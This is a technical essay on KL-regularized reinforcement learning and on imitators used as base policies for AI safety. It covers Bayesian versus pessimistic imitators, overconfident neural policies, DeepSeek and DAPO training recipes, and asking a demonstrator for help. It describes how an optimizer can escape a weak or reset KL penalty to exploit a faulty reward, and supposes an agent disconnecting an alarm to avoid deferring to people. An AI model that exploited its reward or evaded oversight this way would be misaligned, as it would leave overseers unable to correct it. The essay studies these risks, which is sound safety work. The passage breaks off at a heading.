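In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take. Developers use neural networks instead of explicit Bayesian mixtures, and a network's predictions in such situations depend on how it generalizes. In theory, a network can learn to predict like one of these mixtures, but in at least one robotics setting the networks became overconfident.

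### What a low prediction loss guarantees

Language models learn to predict text by minimizing log loss, the average of minus the log of the probability they gave to each token that came next. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain how this can produce a Bayesian predictor. Suppose each training sequence comes from drawing a task at random, with some probability w for each task, and then drawing text from that task. The expected log loss of a predictor ρ is

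entropy(ξ) + KL(ξ ‖ ρ),

where ξ is the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by w. The entropy doesn't depend on ρ, so the loss is lowest when ρ equals ξ. Such a network's weights stay fixed after training, but its predictions change with the context just as the mixture's do.

If the tasks are computer programs, the mixture approaches Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. They concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks trained on ordinary data generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

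*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that accurate prediction is weak evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, because any good predictor exploits visible regularities, whether or not it weights programs by their length. The objection is sound, but the case against the KL penalty requires only that the imitator give some weight to the possibility that the demonstrator will behave as usual until something new happens and then do something else.

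Log loss alone doesn't produce that kind of humility. In Li and Teng's account, the network's uncertainty is about which real task it has been given. If no real demonstrator ever carries out plan x, the best possible predictor gives x probability zero. If the training data contain no alarm, the network's prediction at the alarm has no effect on its training loss. Its prediction there depends on its design and on how training extends the patterns it has learned, so the claim about simplicity matters more than the claim about log loss.

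Li and Teng also show how badly a nearly optimal network can predict after a rare context. Their example is a network that reads sequences of zeros and ones and whose expected loss over a whole sequence is within 0.01 bits of the minimum. After a context that occurs in one sequence in a million, its next 10,000 predictions could all give each symbol a probability of 50 percent, because each such prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only in those rare sequences. Within the same 0.01 bits, the network could instead give the correct symbol a probability of only 1 percent about 1,500 times in a row. A network trained on a finite sample can even give zero probability to an event that the sample didn't include. So a network with a low average loss can still be too uncertain or too confident in new situations.

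Designers can improve the guarantee for a kind of situation by adding more examples of it to the training data. If those examples make up 1 percent of the data, the network's imperfection can add an error about 100 times its excess loss, however rare the situation is in the world. This works for alarms that designers think to include.

### A neural policy that becomes overconfident

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that networks trained to imitate an expert can have too little uncertainty. They trained simulated robots using reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from such a network. For each robot state, the network gave a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing log loss.

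A well-calibrated imitator would be less certain in states the expert never visited, but in these networks σ₀ was small near the expert's trajectories and fell almost to zero away from them. Rudner and colleagues explain that maximum likelihood encourages a network to use its limited capacity on the recorded states. Nothing in the training keeps σ₀ from falling toward zero elsewhere.

The KL penalty depends strongly on σ₀. If the optimizer's actions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

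KL(optimizer ‖ base) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the policy's standard deviation σ is 0.1 and its mean differs from the imitator's mean μ₀ by 0.5. The KL divergence is 1.9 nats when the imitator's standard deviation σ₀ is 1, 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1, and about 1,300 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient used to update the policy contains the term (action − μ₀)/σ₀², which becomes a hundred times larger when σ₀ becomes ten times smaller. When σ₀ is very small, the optimizer therefore makes huge adjustments toward the imitator's mean action, even in states where that action is a poor guess.

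To test this explanation, Rudner and colleagues fixed the imitator's average actions, which achieved 60 percent of the best performance, and changed only the variance, σ₀², to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and rewards stayed low or collapsed. Values below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

Their solution was to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from the recorded states most similar to it. Its variance is small near the data and grows away from them. They tested it on two groups of simulated tasks:

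- In three locomotion tasks, a four-legged "ant", a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker had to learn to move. The expert data were 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each.
- In two tasks with a five-fingered hand, the robot had to turn a pen to a target position or unlatch and open a door. It had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each and received a reward only for completing the task.

The Gaussian-process version did better than every earlier method in the comparison on the locomotion tasks, and at least as well on the hand tasks. It opened the door 90 percent of the time after 100,000 interactions with the simulation, while the previous leading method needed four times as many.

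The most informative test used the door task and gave every imitator the same average actions, so that only the variances differed. The average actions alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time. With variances from neural networks, the trained robot succeeded at most 20 percent of the time and eventually got worse. With variances from the Gaussian process, it succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. The failure therefore came from the networks' misplaced confidence rather than from poor predictions of the expert's actions.

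Simpler repairs didn't work. The failure happened even though the networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Rewarding the network for spread-out predictions, penalizing large weights, and averaging several networks all failed to prevent the collapse. The Gaussian process did as well on the cheetah task with one demonstration as with all 15, but it is slower. With 15,000 data points, a round of training on that task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

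### Uncertainty that helps learning can weaken the penalty

Rudner and colleagues want an imitator that is uncertain away from its data, while Cohen and colleagues warn that an optimizer can exploit this uncertainty. In the example above, raising σ₀ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the penalty for the same departure from about 1,300 nats to 1.9. The smaller penalty lets a robot discover a better way to open a door, but it would also let an agent with a faulty reward discover how to exploit the fault.

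The two papers reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about the reward. Rudner and colleagues reward a robot for opening the door, which is what the designers want, so a robot that departs from the demonstrations and opens it has done well. They measured how fast and reliably agents learn, and didn't test what happens when the reward is wrong. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is wrong and that near-maximal reward is dangerous.

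An overconfident imitator isn't safe either, because it would keep the optimizer close to the network's predictions in the new situation, which may be nothing like what the demonstrator would do. At the chemical plant, regularizing toward such an imitator might prevent plan x, but it might also prevent an evacuation.

An imitator's probability distribution over actions combines two kinds of uncertainty. It can be spread widely because the expert acts in many different ways, or because the expert's behavior is unknown. The KL penalty is small in both cases, but only the first is a good reason to let the optimizer choose freely.

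The robot results don't transfer directly to language models. The robot imitators received only the current state as input, so they couldn't use the optimizer's earlier actions as evidence about the expert. Even with σ₀ at 1, a departure of 1.9 nats at each of 200 steps adds up to about 390 nats. A language model conditions on the whole text so far, so it can assign high probability to a new behavior once that behavior has begun. Language models also learn from far more than 25 demonstrations.

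Their outputs also differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, although whole sequences can be astronomically unlikely. A long and unusual behavior therefore fits within a KL budget only if the model comes to assign it high probability, as Mixtral did with the teacher's silence. The robot results show that networks trained on log loss aren't always humble, but they don't show how humble large language models are in new situations.

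### Which models developers penalize departures from

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 no longer fit that description.

Even when developers use the penalty, the reference model (their name for the base policy) is often not just trained to predict text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that developers have often fine-tuned it on example answers as well. This fine-tuning still minimizes log loss, so the model is still an imitator, and the argument applies with the writers of the examples as the demonstrators.

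Sometimes those writers are AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a text predictor. DeepSeek then collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, rewrote them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned a new model on thousands of them. The next round of reinforcement learning started from that model. A KL penalty toward such a model keeps the optimizer close to an imitation of another optimizer, so even a perfect imitation would not be as safe as a trusted person.

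*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in this direction. DeepSeek trained specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single student to minimize a weighted sum of KL(student ‖ specialist) over more than ten specialists. This replaced the final stage of reinforcement learning used for V4's predecessor. The KL divergence is in the same direction as in the usual penalty, so the student learns to avoid what the relevant specialist would never do. But if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the student reduces its divergence by copying the exploit, so any protection has to come from how DeepSeek trained the specialists.

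### Small penalties and moving references

DeepSeek used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 for R1-Zero. A correct answer earned one unit of reward, so, ignoring the method's rescaling of rewards, the penalty was 0.001 units per nat. Switching to a one-in-a-million behavior would incur a penalty of 0.014 units. Even the 839 nats in the worked total for Theorem 1 would incur a penalty of 0.84 units, less than the reward for one correct answer. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses the same weight and says that this weight leaves the policy substantial freedom to move.

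DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divided R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps into 26 periods. The company explained that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

With a KL penalty, the best policy in each period multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(reward/β). If a reset makes that policy the new reference, the next period multiplies by the same factor again. After n periods the total factor is exp(n · reward/β), the same as keeping the original reference and dividing β by n.

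For example, suppose plan x has a probability of 1/1024 under the original imitator and earns one unit more than the cautious action, and β is 1. Without resets, the best policy follows x only 0.27 percent of the time, however long training lasts. With resets, and if training finds the best policy in each period, the chance keeps growing:

| Periods | Chance of plan x | KL from the original imitator, nats |
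|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 12.7% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 51.7% | 2.89 |
| 10 | 95.6% | 6.44 |

As in the earlier plant example, the total can't exceed 6.93 nats, but in general resets set no upper limit on the divergence from the original model. Actions with exactly zero probability stay impossible, although language models rarely assign a token zero probability. An optimizer under this scheme doesn't need a low-KL way to leave the original imitator, because each reset removes the penalty for earlier divergence.

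*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term and corrects the formula that estimates it from samples. The old formula could give very large weight to tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, which made training noisy. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Both changes are meant to improve training, which is also a common reason for keeping a KL term. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which removing the term made a standard method collapse when rewards were sparse. In those experiments, the term penalized departures from the policy that had just generated the training samples. It kept the updates stable but didn't tie the policy to any trusted demonstrator.

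*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a filter that might do more to block rare actions. DeepSeek leaves out the least likely tokens when generating training samples and applies the same restriction when updating the policy. If such a filter kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach 99 percent of the probability, it would remove the first step of plan x, because the cautious action alone has 99.9 percent. Training would then never sample or reinforce x. However, a harmful plan that begins with fairly ordinary tokens would pass the filter, and the set of tokens the filter keeps changes as the policy changes.

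### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty. The paper argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point. The system scored 50 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 for the standard method it started from. In the paper's step-by-step comparison, that gain is attributed to other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty mattered. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets its weight to zero.

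DAPO still limits each update through clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28 percent between one batch of samples and the next. Clipping does not limit the total change over many batches. At 28 percent per batch, a token with a probability of 1/1024 could approach certainty in about 28 batches.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the KL penalty's weight is zero, the training objective doesn't refer to the original model. The flaw that Cohen and colleagues identified then doesn't arise, because there is no KL penalty. A faulty reward is still dangerous, however, and safety depends more heavily on the reward itself and on other controls.

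These recipes show that the 2024 description is no longer true of all leading models. They don't establish what every leading developer does, and *DAPO* says that reports on leading reasoning models conceal key training details. Cohen and colleagues' argument is now better read as a warning to anyone who plans to rely on a KL penalty for safety than as a description of how developers train their models.

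DeepSeek relied on other measures against faulty rewards when it trained R1. For reasoning tasks, it scored answers with fixed rules instead of neural reward models because it had seen them exploited in large-scale training. It needed learned, preference-based rewards for helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

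## An imitator that takes the lowest probability and asks for help

A Bayesian imitator's probabilities have to add up to 1, so any doubt about the demonstrator gives some probability to actions the demonstrator may never take. An imitator can avoid this if it is allowed to leave some probability unassigned and let the demonstrator act instead. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and Cohen and colleagues later proposed it as a base policy for KL regularization.

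### An agent that plans for the worst case

The design grew out of a reward-seeking agent that Cohen and Hutter described two years earlier in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It selects them from most to least probable until their combined posterior weight exceeds a threshold β, for example 95 percent. It then rates each plan by the lowest reward the plan would earn in any of the selected world-models, and follows the plan with the highest rating.

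An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it also has a mentor who can act for it. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor acts if that reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's best plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

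Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, even one that nobody has described to it. Like the theorem about KL regularization, the proof uses a twin hypothesis, but here the twin makes the agent safer. The twin matches the true world until an event E happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as the twin is among the world-models the agent considers, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

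The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of w. If w and c are both one in a thousand, β must be above 99.999999 percent for this bound to fall below 1 percent.

The pessimistic agent pursues reward rather than imitating its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The 2022 imitator has no reward to pursue and applies the same pessimism to the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions.

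### The algorithm

At each step, the pessimistic imitator does the following:

1. It gives each hypothesis about the demonstrator a posterior weight by Bayes' rule, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The hypotheses it keeps are the top set.
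3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Because of the first step, this imitator, unlike the plain Bayesian imitator in the plant example, never treats its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator.

Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent, and α is 0.1. The second hypothesis has 30 of the top two's 90 points, or 33 percent, so it stays. The third has 9 of the top three's 99 points, or 9.1 percent, so it and the fourth drop out. With α at 0.05, the third would stay as well. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, but the top set never contains more than 1/α hypotheses, because the hypothesis ranked nth can have at most 1/n of the total weight of the top n.

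Suppose the top set contains two hypotheses. Under the first, the demonstrator turns left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. Under the second, the demonstrator turns each way 50 percent of the time. The imitator then turns left 50 percent of the time, turns right 30 percent, and asks for help 20 percent. If the first hypothesis is true, the demonstrator's answers bring the totals to 64 percent left and 36 percent right, so right turns are 1.2 times as common as they would be if the demonstrator always acted. In general, while the true hypothesis is in the top set, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero.

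### The alarm example again

When the alarm goes off in the chemical plant, hypothesis A predicts the cautious action c, and hypothesis B, which has a weight of 1/1024, predicts plan x.

If α is 1/1024 or less, both hypotheses stay in the top set. They agree on ordinary steps, so the imitator takes c without asking. At the alarm, A gives x probability zero and B gives c probability zero, so the lowest probability of every action is zero and the imitator is certain to ask. The demonstrator takes c, which reduces B's weight to zero, so the imitator doesn't need to ask about this alarm again.

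One question can eliminate many hypotheses. If a thousand hypotheses, each with a weight of one in a million, predict different plans for the same alarm, an imitator with α set to one in a million or less asks once, and the answer refutes them all. Hypotheses about different alarms may each need a separate question, and researchers disagree about how many questions the imitator would need to ask in practice.

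With α at 0.01, B's weight is too small for the top set, so the imitator considers only A and takes c at the alarm without asking. That works here because B is false, but the imitator has no evidence that B is false. If the demonstrator would evacuate when the alarm sounds, and the hypothesis that predicts this had the same 1/1024 weight as B, the imitator would drop that hypothesis too and keep following the checklist during the emergency. It would also never discover the mistake, because it learns only from the demonstrator's actions and would not ask for one.

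### A travel agent's recommendations

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the algorithm on an invented case in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. The clients like variety, so the agent makes each choice at random. The probability of "yes" can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the 12 combinations of client and question, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses.

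A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the set the client wants. If the client wants "yes" every time, a single "no" makes the client leave.

At the first request, the imitator is almost certain to ask for help. For every question, the answer is always "yes" under some hypotheses, so the lowest probability of any recommendation that contains a "no" is zero. The imitator gives four "yes" answers with the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns them, (1/3)⁴ or 1/81, and asks for help with the remaining probability, 80/81. A plain imitator that averaged the hypotheses equally would answer "no" to each question a third of the time, and could lose a client with its first recommendation.

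The imitator becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported hypothesis assigned a 22 percent probability to a particular recommendation to the second client. Other hypotheses in the top set assigned it between 11 and 44 percent, so the imitator used the lowest, 11 percent.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the case 20 times for 32,768 steps each. Clients make about 12,300 requests in a run of that length. The imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, with a spread of about 53, so it handled roughly 96 percent of the requests alone. No client left in any run.

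A rough calculation explains the number of questions. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 1/3 and a rival hypothesis assigns it 2/3. Each "yes" from the demonstrator doubles the rival's weight relative to the truth and each "no" halves it, so on average the relative weight halves once every three answers. It needs about 47 halvings, or 140 answers, to fall to 10⁻¹⁴. Three clients therefore require about 420 questions.

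The case is easy because the false hypotheses make different predictions about everyday requests, so ordinary answers soon refute them. None of them is like hypothesis B, which matches the truth until a rare event and then departs from it. The runs are good evidence that the imitator stops asking about routine decisions, but they don't show how often it would ask when many hypotheses resemble B.

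### Why the true hypothesis stays in the top set

The imitator's safety depends on keeping the true hypothesis in the top set. Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper shows that if this hypothesis has prior weight w, the probability that it ever leaves the set is at most α/w. For the travel agent, this bound is about one in 190 million.

The proof follows the number 1/(posterior weight of the truth), which starts at 1/w. Each time the demonstrator acts, this number changes by the factor

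(average probability of the action over all hypotheses) / (true probability of the action).

The expected factor is the sum, over all actions, of each action's factor times its true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of average probabilities that is at most 1. So the number doesn't rise on average, and it can be compared to the price of a share with no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most one in ten, since otherwise buying at the start and selling at that level would be profitable on average. For the truth's weight to fall to α, the number has to reach 1/α, which is w/α times its starting value, so the chance of that is at most α/w.

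### Why the questions become rarer

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless. Theorem 1 limits the asking. With N possible actions,

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ N · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so the chance of asking must shrink toward zero. The expected number of steps on which θ is at least 10 percent is at most 1,000 times the bound. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

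To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that the imitator saw what the demonstrator would do at every step. The weighted average of the leading hypotheses would then converge on the truth, with an expected sum of squared errors of at most 6/w + 3. Each hypothesis in the top set contributes at least a share α to the average of itself and those ranked above it. If its predictions were far from the truth, including it would noticeably worsen that average, so its errors must shrink too, though they can be about 1/α times larger. Squaring the errors gives a factor of α⁻², and adding them up over as many as 1/α hypotheses gives α⁻³. Since hypotheses close to the truth are also close to one another, the leftover probability θ shrinks, and the sum of its squares is finite.

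The real imitator observes the demonstrator's action only when it asks for help, which it does with probability θ. A disagreement of size θ therefore produces evidence only a fraction θ of the time, so the proof multiplies θ² by θ, which gives the cube.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Two further theorems compare what happens in the world when the imitator is running to what would happen if the demonstrator always acted. Both require a condition the paper calls fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A travel agent who became careless because the imitator asked for advice only once in 67 steps would break this condition.

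The first result bounds KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), which can be infinite for a plain Bayesian imitator. If the truth stays in the top set, this divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step goes to zero.

The other result is that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Each step can increase an event's probability by a factor of at most 1 + θ. If the values of θ over a run always added up to 3, no event could become more than e³, or about 20, times as likely. But Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, and a rare event might be one in which the imitator keeps asking for help for an unusually long time, so the guarantee is much weaker. As the event's probability p under the demonstrator shrinks, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks only in inverse proportion to a power of log(1/p).

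In a comment on Cohen's 2021 forum post about the imitator, Christiano asked about limiting the chance of a catastrophe to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the weakness was in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

### How loose the bounds are

For the travel agent, N is 17, because there are 16 possible recommendations and a null action for steps without a request. Theorem 1's bound is then

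17 · 10⁴² · (24 · 531,441 + 12), or about 2 · 10⁵⁰.

The actual sum of θ³ can't exceed the expected number of questions, about 487, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. Even if the imitator asked at every step, the sum would be only 32,768. An agent that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 · 10²⁶ steps, still far too few for the bound to rule anything out.

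The bound also changes with α far more than the behavior should change. The estimates below use the same calculation as before, with about three answers for each halving.

| α | Chance of ever losing the truth, at most | Estimated questions | Bound on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5% | 240 | 2 · 10³² |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 in a billion | 420 | 2 · 10⁵⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁸ | 5 in 10²³ | 840 | 2 · 10⁹² |

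Reducing α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ roughly doubles the estimated number of questions but multiplies the bound by 10⁴². The estimate applies only to hypotheses that ordinary answers can distinguish. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the bound's cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

The bound on unlikely events is even weaker because it builds on Theorem 1. For the travel agent's 32,768 steps, it falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about e^(−6 · 10¹⁹). In practice, the theory gives a useful guarantee for acts the demonstrator would never commit, but almost none for acts it would commit very rarely.

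### Choosing alpha and including the truth

Designers have to choose α without knowing w. The 2022 paper recommends a value a few orders of magnitude below w, but gives no general way to estimate it. In the travel agent case, w is one divided by the number of hypotheses. For a real person and a prior based on program length, w could be extremely small. If the shortest accurate description of the person took 1,000 bits, α would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the guarantee to be meaningful, and Theorem 1's bound would exceed 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

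Training on demonstrations before the imitator starts to act can help. If the next demonstrated action rules out hypotheses that hold half the weight, the truth's weight doubles, so about a thousand such actions could raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to a substantial share. Designers could then use that posterior as the new prior and choose a much larger α. But training doesn't help against hypotheses like B, which agree with the truth on every training example.

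All the safety results also assume realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often infeasible, since a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. The imitator asks for help only when its leading hypotheses disagree, so it can't detect an error they all share. Suppose the true demonstrator would evacuate at the alarm, but every hypothesis in the collection predicts c with certainty. The imitator will then take c without asking for help, however small α is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest, but don't prove, that if the best approximation in the collection rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will plausibly also cause them rarely.

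*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with the assumption that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the possible loss proportional to the distance between the two. An agent can then act on its own near situations where the mentor has shown it what to do, and ask for help when it is far from all of them. This avoids computing a posterior, which is intractable in complex environments.

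Similarity alone isn't enough, because Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. They also prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can go to zero. The algorithm has to know this class in advance, so designers still need a collection of policies that includes the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward, again with a rate of asking that goes to zero.

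## Using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy

A pessimistic imitator on its own does roughly what its demonstrator would do, so it earns about the same reward. To get more, Cohen and colleagues add an optimizer and use the pessimistic imitator as its base policy. The optimizer still maximizes the proxy reward under a KL budget, but the budget now limits its divergence from the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to each action, rather than from the hypotheses' average.

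### Why the budget carries over to the demonstrator

Here μ is the demonstrator, ν_α is the pessimistic imitator and π is the optimizer. Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper assumes that μ never leaves the top set. This holds with probability at least 1 − α/w if the truth has prior weight w. The proof has four steps.

1. Since ν_α takes the minimum over the top set and μ is in the set, ν_α(a | h) ≤ μ(a | h) for every action a and history h.
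2. The probability of a sequence is a product of such terms, so ν_α gives no sequence of actions more probability than μ does.
3. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so ln(π/ν_α) ≥ ln(π/μ) for every sequence.
4. A KL divergence averages these logs over the sequences that π produces, with the same weights on both sides. So KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ), whatever the agent observes.

Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 20 percent of the time, and the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it is 5 percent. An optimizer that always takes the action uses ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of its budget, while its divergence from the demonstrator is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats. If the demonstrator never takes the action, the lowest probability is zero, so no finite budget allows it.

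A Bayesian imitator lacks this property because it averages over models, so each twin in the proof of Theorem 1 adds probability to the optimizer's plan. The pessimistic imitator takes the minimum over the top set, so adding a twin to that set can lower an action's probability but never raise it.

The protection is as strong as regularizing to the demonstrator, and no stronger, so an optimizer can still make the demonstrator's rare mistakes common.

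The guarantee applies at every level of detail. A LessWrong reader of Cohen, Hutter and colleagues wanted to penalize abnormal high-level summaries of a text as well as abnormal tokens, because strange texts with a low divergence would probably have strange summaries. But grouping texts by their summaries can't increase the KL divergence, so if a policy is within b nats of the demonstrator, the distribution of its summaries is also within b nats of the demonstrator's.

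The assumption that the top set contains the true demonstrator can fail once an optimizer is acting. Suppose the demonstrator turns left half the time, and a false hypothesis with equal prior weight says 90 percent. An optimizer that turns left ten times in a row uses 6.9 nats of the KL budget. If the imitator counts those turns as evidence about the demonstrator, the false hypothesis becomes 357 times as likely as the truth, and with α at 1 percent the truth drops out of the top set. The algorithm of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoids this by learning only from actions that the demonstrator chose. The 2024 definition weights hypotheses by the whole history, so designers would have to add the earlier algorithm's rule.

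### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The title of the 2024 paper states the principle behind ordinary KL regularization, "don't do anything I wouldn't do", which Cohen and colleagues propose to replace with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With a Bayesian imitator as the base policy, the optimizer has to avoid only actions that the imitator is certain the demonstrator would never take. A pessimistic imitator also makes it avoid actions when the imitator is uncertain whether the demonstrator would ever take them.

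The pessimistic imitator distinguishes two situations in which a Bayesian imitator assigns the same probabilities. Suppose a plant has two shutdown procedures. In the first situation, every leading hypothesis has the operators using each procedure half the time. In the second, one hypothesis has them always using the first procedure, and an equally likely hypothesis has them always using the second. The Bayesian imitator assigns each procedure 50 percent in both situations. The pessimistic imitator also assigns 50 percent in the first, so the optimizer can choose either procedure with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. In the second, where the hypotheses disagree, it assigns both procedures zero, and the optimizer can't choose either one.

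### When the optimizer declines to act

The pessimistic probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the leading hypotheses disagree, because each action gets its lowest estimate and the lowest estimates come from different hypotheses. If the total is s, an optimizer that always picks an action has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/s) at that step. It reaches this minimum by dividing every probability by s.

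At the travel agent's first request, the imitator's action probabilities add up to 1/81, so acting without help uses at least 4.4 nats. That may be within the KL limit, and it is consistent with Theorem 4, since every hypothesis gives four "yes" answers a probability of at least 1/81. At the plant's new alarm, the total is zero, so any policy that always acts has infinite divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to pick an action. Its action probabilities can then also add up to less than 1, and ideally it asks the demonstrator whenever it declines.

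Designers must choose a score for interrupted histories. Cohen and colleagues leave the choice open, but note that a score of zero would encourage the optimizer to act whenever its KL constraint allows. The score also affects what the optimizer does before an interruption. For example, one way of running the plant might score 0.9 but have a 20 percent chance of setting off an alarm that requires the optimizer to decline to act, while a slower way scores 0.8 with no alarms.

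| Score for declining | Faster way | Slower way | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Slower way |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Faster way |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Decline at once |

A score of 0.7 might be a fair estimate of what the demonstrator would achieve after taking over. A high score makes the optimizer useless, while a score of zero makes it avoid situations that call for help. It might do this by disconnecting the alarm, but the KL budget rules that out if no operator would ever do it.

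An optimizer that uses its KL budget to avoid asking for help also gets fewer answers, so the hypotheses' predictions differ for longer. The 2022 limit on asking applies to an imitator that asks with all the probability it doesn't assign to actions. Cohen and colleagues don't prove a similar limit for an optimizer that can use its KL budget to act instead.

Theorem 4 covers only the actions that the optimizer picks itself. Suppose the demonstrator turns left or right equally often, and the imitator assigns 50 percent to left and zero to right. An optimizer that copies these probabilities and asks the demonstrator the other half of the time has no divergence from its base policy. But once the demonstrator's answers are included, 75 percent of the turns are to the left, which is a divergence of 0.13 nats from the demonstrator. Over a long run, the divergence of the combined actions can exceed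 the budget by at most one nat per expected request. Actions the demonstrator never takes still have probability zero.

### How many questions the demonstrator must answer

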